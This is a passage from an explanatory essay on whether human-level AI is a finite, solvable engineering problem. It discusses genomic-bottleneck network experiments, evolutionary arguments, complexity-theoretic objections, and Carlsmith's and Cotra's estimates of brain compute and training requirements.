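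In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested the idea with artificial neural networks. Their "p-network" corresponds to the brain and performs a task. A much smaller "g-network" corresponds to the genome and generates the p-network's weights, which set the strength of its connections. Each neuron in the p-network has a label made of 0s and 1s. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole p-network.

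The team gave the p-network a short period of ordinary training, then trained the g-network to predict the resulting weights. They replaced the p-network's weights with these predictions and repeated the cycle, 500 times in all for the simplest task. They then measured how well a freshly generated p-network performed before any training of its own.

For handwritten digits, the p-network had 636,010 parameters and reached about 98 percent accuracy with ordinary training. A g-network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, generated a p-network that scored 94 percent straight away. A g-network with only 613 parameters generated one that scored 79 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When the team shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so accuracy depended on the arrangement of the weights and not only on their typical size.

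| Task | Compression | Performance before further training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322× | 94% (98% after ordinary training) |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038× | 79% (98% after ordinary training) |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92× | 76% (89% after ordinary training) |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500× | Close to the trained level |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9× | Close to the trained level |

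These results show that a short set of rules can specify a much larger network that works from the start. But they achieve far less compression than a brain requires, which is about 600,000 times for the whole genome and about 7 million times for the high estimate of the brain's share. Their compression ratios also depend on how many unnecessary parameters the original network had. A simple classifier with 7,850 parameters can recognise about 92 percent of the same handwritten digits, so the task didn't need 636,010. Shuvaev and colleagues note that other methods can remove 90 percent of a typical network's parameters with little loss.

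Learning matters more than initial performance for strong AI, and the evidence on learning is mixed. In the photograph task, the compressed networks performed better at first but then improved no faster than ordinary ones. A network generated from rules for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random network, as though it first had to unlearn the digits.

Rules from the photograph task did transfer to recognising house numbers, working as well as a copy of all the original weights with 92 times fewer parameters. When the team transferred only the network's first layer, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 for direct copying. The simulated cheetah also adapted faster to 50 percent stronger gravity when its network came from a g-network. The uncompressed networks had often learned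 odd ways of moving, such as sliding on the cheetah's back, which worked poorly in the stronger gravity.

Compression can therefore favour general patterns, as Zador suggested, but not reliably. The method also differs from evolution, because the results of each p-network's training feed directly back into the g-network. Animals do not pass on what they learn by rewriting their DNA. The team acknowledged this difference and used the method because it was efficient.

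Later work has tried other kinds of rules. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a stochastic version that stores a probability distribution for each weight and draws the weights at random from those distributions. This is closer to how a brain grows, because chance affects that growth too.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a small network to generate the connections between repeated modules of 20 to 80 neurons. One task was to work out whether the last few digits in a stream of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s, and they made it harder by adding digits to remember. Training the connections directly required more parameters for every extra digit, but the size of the small network stayed almost constant. The connections it generated also withstood random disturbance better when the modules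 had fewer than 60 neurons. The result fits the idea that evolution can reuse a working module with little extra genetic information. But the task suits repetition unusually well, since each extra digit requires much the same operation as the last.

*L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) describes an encoding in which each symbol expands into four symbols at the next level, until the symbols fill a grid of connections. Doubling the number of neurons adds only one level of rules, so the length of the code grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Shuvaev and colleagues calculated the same kind of growth for the smallest possible g-network. At that rate, even a network with billions of neurons could have a very short description. But a short code can describe only a tiny fraction of all possible networks, and none of these experiments has shown that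 this fraction includes a network that can learn as broadly as a person.

### What a newborn has and what an adult has learned

The information in a human brain comes from the genome, which evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and from experience during a single lifetime. The size of the genome can limit only the information that comes through the genome. It can't be used to estimate how much an adult's vocabulary, memories and professional skills add.

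The boundary between what is innate and what is learned is not sharp. Zador cites place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular location and together form a map of its surroundings. Young rats form such a map the first time they explore an open space outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate. The content of each map is learned and changes when the rat enters a new environment. Human babies can likewise tell faces apart soon after birth, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom.

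Zador argues that animals are born with much more than a general learning method. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. These animals have too little time to learn such behaviour from scratch. Zador therefore compares training an artificial network to evolution and individual learning combined, because training has to supply both innate and learned abilities.

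If Zador is right, some of the 6 to 66 megabytes that might build the brain is closer to the contents of a partly trained network than to code. The simplest version of the argument treats the genome as the code and assumes everything else comes from training. Zador's view would help Carmack's case in one way, because developers can try to replace innate knowledge with training data instead of writing it all into the program. But some of the innate structure may let animals learn quickly, and more data might be a poor substitute for it.

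Zador concluded that a machine with human abilities would have to follow the same design principles as a brain. Language models have since weakened that conclusion. He wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, but current systems hold long conversations without brain-like wiring or childhood experience. Brain-like design may still be useful, particularly for movement and for learning from few examples, where Zador's comparison with animals has held up better.

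### The size of today's AI systems

Today's language models also combine short code with much learned content. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most chatbots) in about 300 lines of Python and trains it with about 300 more. The program can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

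Those 600 lines rely on software libraries with more than a million lines of their own. This is the translation cost c again, and counting only the 600 lines would hide it. In this case, though, most of the extra code provides speed and convenience. Karpathy's later project llm.c includes a version that trains GPT-2 on an ordinary processor in about 1,000 lines of C, without the large libraries. At forty characters per line, that is 40 kilobytes, or about a thousandth of the 40 megabytes that Carmack gave for the brain's share of DNA. (It still needs a compiler to turn the C into instructions for the processor.)

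The learned part is far larger. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes, about 450 times the size of one copy of the human genome. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly four characters per token, that is 1.2 terabytes of text. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes.

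In principle, anyone with the training code, the data and the random numbers from the original run could recompute the weights. The description length of the weights therefore cannot exceed the combined length of these three, nearly all of which is data. A very short program can acquire a wide range of abilities if it has enough text to learn from.

This is better evidence for a small program than the genome is, because the code already runs on computers and needs no translation from DNA. But a teaching program leaves out much of the software companies write to build a leading model, including code to clean the data, coordinate thousands of processors and train the model further on human feedback and practice tasks. Companies rarely publish all of this code, so its total length is unknown. Much of it makes training cheaper or adds content, and it may contain few new ideas per line.

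Children also learn language from far fewer words. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million, while DeepSeek-V3's training data contained roughly 100,000 times as many. The comparison is rough because a child also sees, touches and moves, and the model learned many languages and subjects that no child knows. Even so, the 40 kilobytes of code in llm.c clearly don't reproduce the genome's program. Part of the difference may be innate knowledge, which today's systems can replace with more data. If part of it is a better way of learning, the code for it could still be short, but researchers would have to discover it first.

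## Does a finite problem mean one that engineers can solve?

People who call strong AI a finite problem often conflate the claims that a solution exists, that it is short, and that people can find it in a reasonable time. Brains show that a solution exists. The genome and the code of today's AI systems are evidence that it is short, but none of this shows how long it will take to find.

A problem can be finite and still be very hard to solve. More than twenty years ago, the security company RSA published a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has yet announced what the primes are, even though each one fits in 128 bytes and a laptop could check a proposed pair in a fraction of a second.

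Carmack's 40 megabytes are 3.2 × 10⁸ bits, so a program of that size is one of 2^320,000,000 possible strings, a number with about 96 million digits. A computer that tested a billion billion strings per second for ten billion years could test every string of 117 bits, which is fewer than fifteen typed characters. Many different programs would presumably work, but even if 99.9 percent of the bits could take any value, the other 320,000 would allow about 10^96,000 combinations, still too many to search blindly.

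### What narrows the search

A search can go much faster if the searcher can see partial success. A lock with 100 dials of ten digits each has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. A thief has practically no chance of opening it if it gives no sign until every dial is right, but needs at most 1,000 tries if each dial clicks at its correct digit.

Evolution must have had something like those clicks. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), a philosophical paper on what evolution implies about AI, cites a very rough estimate that 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Even if each had carried a different genome, 10⁴⁰ creatures could have tried every possible DNA sequence only up to 66 letters long. Natural selection produced much longer useful sequences because animals with slightly better eyes or memories left more descendants, so small improvements could accumulate.

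Neural network training has an even better guide, the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. The number of possibilities is therefore a poor measure of how hard a search is. GPT-3's parameters take up almost 9,000 times as many bits as a 40-megabyte program, yet OpenAI found useful values for them in a single training run.

Gradient descent finds parameters, but the missing ideas are mostly about the code. Researchers can't change a line of code by a thousandth and see whether the program becomes slightly more intelligent, so they change the method, train a network with it and compare the results. This works well when each idea helps a little by itself, but an idea that helps only in combination with two others can look useless for years.

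Researchers can also copy from a working example. Convolutional networks, which started the deep-learning boom in image recognition, owe their basic layout to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of vision in cats. Reinforcement learning drew on experiments in how animals respond to rewards. In both cases, engineers borrowed a broad principle and worked out the details themselves.

Engineers may be limited in how much more they can copy from the brain. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, argues that neuroscientists should expect to find few robust links between brain measurements and behaviour, and that complexity may make it impossible to reduce one to the other. That would seriously hinder reverse-engineering a whole brain, as Kurzweil hoped to do, but it would matter less to someone looking for one more principle to borrow.

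### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that engineers can probably build human-level AI before long, because blind evolution has already produced human intelligence. Engineers do have some advantages over evolution, which was not directed at intelligence. Much of natural selection acted on other things, such as contests between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom accept all this, but they note that the argument still needs a separate reason for optimism about engineers.

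They also question whether human evolution shows that intelligence was reasonably easy to evolve. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000 of them, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect. A survey of lottery winners would similarly find that everyone in it had won, whatever the odds.

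Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this position. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Under the self-sampling assumption, each person should reason as if she were randomly selected from all observers who exist. Before learning her room number, she should consider heads and tails equally likely. If she then learns that it is 10 or lower, she should favour heads by 100 to 1, because everyone gets such a number after heads but only one person in a hundred does after tails.

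Under the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers, so she should favour tails by 100 to 1 before she knows her room number. Learning that the number is 10 or lower brings her back to even odds.

The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would produce 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Even evidence favouring the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one would make almost no difference. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation. The objection seems right for forecasting AI, since no discovery about brains or fossils could realistically change the answer.

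Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how hard it was for them to evolve. Other facts about evolution can still help, because the selection effect guarantees only that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, not in other branches of the tree of life.

Distantly related animals evolved complex learning independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The ancestors of crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.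 If complex learning had required an astronomically unlikely accident after the first nervous systems, it would hardly have evolved several times on one planet.

In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists possibilities that the animal evidence leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, or the step up from a chimpanzee, crow or octopus may be very hard. The common ancestor's brain may also, by luck, have been unusually easy to extend. Eyes evolved separately in many groups of animals, but they all rely on a shared inheritance, proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had. The absence of a second human-level species is only weak evidence that the last step is hard, because humans may have prevented one from evolving by driving their closest relatives to extinction and taking over the niche.

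The timing of human evolution gives further evidence. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so humans appeared roughly four fifths of the way through the available time. The physicist Brandon Carter reasoned that if intelligence normally evolved quickly, it should have appeared much earlier, and that it would be a coincidence if its typical evolution time matched the lifetime of a star. He concluded that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve than most planets have.

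The same timing limits how many lucky steps evolution can have needed. A step counts as hard if it would normally take longer than the planet's habitable period. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete all n steps, the share that do so in the first four fifths of the available time is therefore 0.8ⁿ. That is 80 percent for one hard step and about 21 percent for seven, the figure that the economist Robin Hanson calculated. For a hundred hard steps, it is about two in ten billion. Evolution may therefore have needed a few lucky steps, but almost certainly not hundreds.

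This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Hanson compared them to locks that someone has to pick within an hour, with only the successes reported. Among the successes, a lock that normally takes a million years to pick takes about as long as one that normally takes ten hours. The model does imply that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

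Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument still has perhaps moderate support after accounting for the selection effect. The animal evidence is the most useful part for AI, because it suggests that a path of small improvements leads from very simple nervous systems to quite clever animals. But evolution took more than half a billion years to follow that path, and repeating its search on computers would take an impractical amount of computing power. So engineers could still need a very long time to build something that evolution produced easily.

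### A claimed proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows too fast as the problem gets larger. A method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps when n is 100, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that creating human-like AI through machine learning is intractable. If they are right, strong AI could be possible in principle but impossible to build in practice.

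They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and all of them come from a distribution D, which describes how people behave. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that satisfies

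Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described in n bits, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the chance that a random behaviour would be human-like. The program only has to beat that chance by a small margin, ε(n), which must not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, and she knows that a suitable program exists.

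The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. It also receives a promise that either a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to work out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this is intractable, and van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction:

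1. Suppose that a fast method, M, can solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat its strings as situations and its single bits as behaviours, and give them to M.
3. Run M many times, test the resulting programs on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so M cannot exist.

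Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call today's systems "decoys" and predict that the systems' resemblance to people will disappear under rigorous testing.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the argument fails at step 2. M is supposed to learn human behaviour, but the data in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still be unable to learn the output of a cipher. The proof works only if M has to learn every such pattern, and then it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists already knew.

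Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

The proof also cannot show that one particular program is hard to find. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program for human behaviour exists. A method that ignored all the data and printed that program would solve Dr. Ingenia's problem immediately. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but its possibility shows that the difficulty is in discovering the program, not in how computing time grows with n.

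Language models are further evidence against the conclusion. A chatbot's answer to a question is very often something a person would write, while a random string of characters almost never is. Careful tests may reveal many differences between chatbots and people, as van Rooij and colleagues say, but their definition only requires a system to do slightly better than chance.

Part of van Rooij and colleagues' argument still holds. No method can learn every pattern efficiently, so a successful one needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, have a bias that suits natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find good enough biases for strong AI, though no one has proved that finding them is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right, and Guerzhoy agrees, that a solution can exist without anyone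 being bound to discover it.

He thinks a repaired proof would face serious barriers. It would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. People who claim that nature's problems are easy face the same difficulty. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses evolution as evidence that protein folding is easy. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* objects that his claim covers "all proteins relevant to life", a class nobody has defined precisely. The objection is mathematically fair, but biologists can use AlphaFold's predictions for many natural proteins without a theorem about the rest.

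Guerzhoy's criticism has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument based on the P versus NP problem. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only moderately with their size, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes cannot tractably produce human-level language, then either P equals NP or humans are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. He finds it more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ than to accept such an accident.

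Intractability describes how the computation a problem requires grows with its size, so a problem of one fixed size can be solvable with enough time, even if larger versions are hopeless. Evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. It also didn't have to learn from samples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't directly contradict a theorem about learning from them. Guerzhoy's argument is more useful as a reminder that anyone who makes a general claim that minds are too hard to make has to explain how nature made them.

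Worst-case results often tell us little about how hard a problem is in practice. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about the theory of computing, observes that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits expected if P equalled NP, while encrypted messages remain secure.

### Penrose's objection

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects the assumption that a computer could do everything a brain does. His argument starts from the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that, for any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for basic arithmetic, it is possible to construct a statement, G, that is true but that nobody can prove with those rules. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that G is true, so their understanding cannot come from following such rules. Since a computer program does follow formal rules,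 he concludes that it cannot match human understanding.

The usual reply is that mathematicians know G is true only if they know the rules are consistent. They can prove that if the rules are consistent then G is true, but a computer following the same rules can prove that too. To do better than the computer, they would have to know that the rules behind their own reasoning never lead to a contradiction. Nobody has written those rules down, and mathematicians sometimes make mistakes. Turing noted in 1950 that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human mind has no such limits. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness to language models, accepts that human reasoning faces the same limit if it is a finite formal system.

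Penrose has also suggested that the brain uses undiscovered physics that no ordinary computer can reproduce. If he is right, the brain shows that a physical system can be intelligent, but not that a digital computer can. Engineers would then have to discover the physics and build a new kind of machine. Very little evidence supports this, and computers have recently made progress in mathematics, the field he considers beyond them. Computational Complexity calls AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, about equal distances between points, an impressive achievement. It also warns that people have tried AI on hundreds of other problems without progress. But human mathematicians fail at most open problems too.

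### Birds, aeroplanes and the sun

Moravec compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Van Rooij and colleagues instead quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who remarked that "flying pigs are also possible in principle". Other existence proofs have led to working machines after very different lengths of time.

People watched birds for thousands of years without learning to fly. Many inventors copied the most obvious feature, flapping wings, and failed. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley drew an aircraft with fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion, and progress became much faster once others worked on lift and propulsion separately. Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s. The Wright brothers tested some 200 wing shapes in a small wind tunnel in 1901, and flew two years later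 with a petrol engine that their mechanic had built in a few weeks. It took a century to turn Cayley's central idea into an aeroplane, even with birds to study.

Engineering has delayed fusion power much more than the search for a central idea has. In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that the sun gets its energy by fusing hydrogen into helium. Physicists produced fusion in a bomb in 1952 and were already trying to control it for electricity. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No power station yet runs on fusion, although physicists have understood the basic reaction for most of the time since 1920.

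The sun is a poor model for a power station. Its gravity holds the hot gas together, and no laboratory can copy that because the sun is 330,000 times as heavy as Earth. It also burns so slowly that a cubic metre of its core produces only a few hundred watts, about as much as a compost heap. A useful reactor has to run several times hotter than the sun's core and hold the gas in place by some other means. A bird's wing, by contrast, works in ordinary air at a size people can build.

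The time experiments take also matters. Lilienthal could glide many times in an afternoon and adjust his wings between attempts. A large fusion experiment can take decades to build, so each mistake delays progress much longer. Aircraft builders also benefited from the light petrol engines that carmakers had developed, and AI researchers have benefited similarly from video-game chips.

The brain resembles the bird more than the sun in most of these respects. It works at body temperature, weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses little power, so engineers can create the conditions it needs. Its history is harder to copy, because natural selection acted on brains in real bodies for hundreds of millions of years.

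A researcher can train a small network in minutes, while a leading language model takes months and a large data centre. The search for missing ideas will go faster if researchers can tell from small networks whether an idea works. That seems likely for continual learning, because a honeybee learns from new experience throughout its life with fewer than a million neurons. It is less likely for abilities that only humans have, such as doing original science, because there is no small brain to copy.

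## How much computing power would matching the brain take?

Even a researcher with all the right ideas would need a computer powerful enough to use them, and the brain offers a way to estimate how powerful. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The speed needed to run a finished system is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the work needed to train it is measured in total FLOP. Training takes far more FLOP than a single run because it involves running the system over and over. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

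### Running a system as capable as a brain

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was trying to give robots stereo vision on a computer that did about a million operations per second. His adviser, McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for strong AI and that theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec found the machine far too slow even for simple vision and decided to work out how much speed the whole brain would need.

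His best-known method starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckoned that it detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

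The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody has measured that fraction. If it were 1/3,000, the same match would support an estimate of about 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

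Moravec's figure had already grown a hundredfold by then. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that he first got 10¹² by counting switching operations in the brain, then 10¹³ by scaling up from the retina by neuron count. He reached 10¹⁴ by scaling by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina.

In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap computers would reach this speed in the 2020s, and he was about right. Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s more than enough for strong AI. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he notes that the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, can do 8.3 × 10¹³. No robot with human abilities followed, so speed was clearly not the only thing missing. The card may also have too little memory. It has 24 gigabytes, while Moravec allowed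 100 terabytes, one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections.

Carlsmith made a more careful estimate for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He gave the most weight to signals between neurons. A neuron sends out electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through connections called synapses. In the shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so that

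10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second.

One FLOP per signal is enough for a very simple model of how a spike affects the next neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. Multiplying by the number of signals per second gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, enough to run many of the models that neuroscientists use. He thinks the same range probably covers learning as well. He expects the brain's other ways of signalling to add little, because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precise.

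Some evidence suggests a higher estimate. One group of researchers trained a deep network to imitate a single neuron, and modeling the whole brain in that much detail could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also objects that Moravec's estimate leaves out some of what the retina does. A real retina can anticipate motion, adapt to different lighting and signal when something expected fails to appear. Deep networks that predict its output use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But these networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

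Lower estimates may be right because neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a program might not need to model each one. Evolution also had to build the brain out of cells that grow, need feeding and fit inside a skull, and a program doesn't face those constraints. Carlsmith finds these arguments stronger than the ones for higher estimates.

Physics suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP for each bit it erases, then about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

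Carlsmith thinks that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10 percent. He is estimating how much would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. In 2020, ten V100 graphics processors, at about $10,000 each, could together reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If Carlsmith is right, many laboratories already had computers fast enough to run strong AI but lacked the program.

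### Cotra's biological anchors

Training can produce a program that nobody knows how to write, so the cost of training says more about when strong AI might arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used biological quantities to estimate this cost. A biological anchor is a quantity of this kind, such as the computation a brain performs in one lifetime. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* (2022) summarises her draft report, which runs to more than 200 pages. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI.)

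Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model might not match people at every cognitive task, so her forecast is not exactly about strong AI. She asked how many FLOP it would take to train one with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much computation.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
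|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that needs 1 second to 17 minutes of experience per example | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
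| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | Every anchor is too low | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

by the age of 32. Cotra thought this was much too low and used a median 10,000 times higher. Engineers rarely match nature's efficiency, and if such small amounts were enough, AlphaStar, a system that DeepMind had trained to play the video game *StarCraft II*, would have had a substantial chance of being transformative.

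Cotra's allowance for inefficiency is hard to justify. She estimated that AI at the time was about 300 times worse than the brain, using comparisons such as a dialysis machine with a kidney and a solar panel with a leaf. The commenter David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in *Open Thread 422*, points out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020. They would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. This matters because her model starts with the computing power required in 2020 and reduces it each year as methods improve.

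The three neural network anchors assume that a transformative model does about as much computation as a brain for each "subjective second". This is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. A rule based on existing networks then gives the number of training examples for a network of this size. The remaining quantity is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. The total is

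FLOP per subjective second × number of examples × horizon length.

The horizon might be the time it takes to read a sentence if the task is to judge whether the sentence is true, or months if the task is to run a business. Cotra considered the horizon one of her largest uncertainties, and it could be anything from one second to a billion seconds.

These anchors assume that AI learns far more slowly than people do. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per subjective second, the short-horizon median of 10³² FLOP is enough for 10¹⁷ seconds of experience, or about three billion years, whereas a person becomes an expert in a few decades.

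The genome anchor uses the size of the genome, about 750 million bytes, as the number of parameters that training has to set. It treats DNA as the product of learning by evolution, much as Zador does. The network would have few parameters but would still do as much computation per second as a brain. A genome can be judged only after an animal has lived with it, so Cotra used a horizon of years. The resulting median is 10³³ FLOP, a billion times the raw lifetime figure.

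For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm on average. Spread over the time since the first neurons, the total of 10⁴¹ FLOP is a few thousand FLOP/s per animal, or roughly one operation every second or two for each connection in *C. elegans*. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that this leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. The total could therefore be too low for repeating evolution, though engineers would presumably look for a method that needs less computation.

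### How the anchors led to 2050

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better methods would halve the FLOP needed every two to three years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She also limited how far prices could fall and how much methods could improve.

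A simplified example gives a date close to hers. Suppose that a developer in 2025 spends $1 billion on a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2050, prices have halved ten times, so each dollar buys about 1,000 times as much computing. If methods double in efficiency every 2.5 years, each FLOP also achieves about 1,000 times as much. Spending has reached its limit of roughly $300 billion, 300 times the starting amount. The developer can then afford the equivalent of

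10²⁶ × 1,000 × 1,000 × 300 = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP,

which is the median for the medium-horizon anchor. The cheaper anchors (lifetime, short horizon and genome) have a combined weight of 30 percent, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 60. The halfway point therefore falls within it, and so the median date is around 2050.

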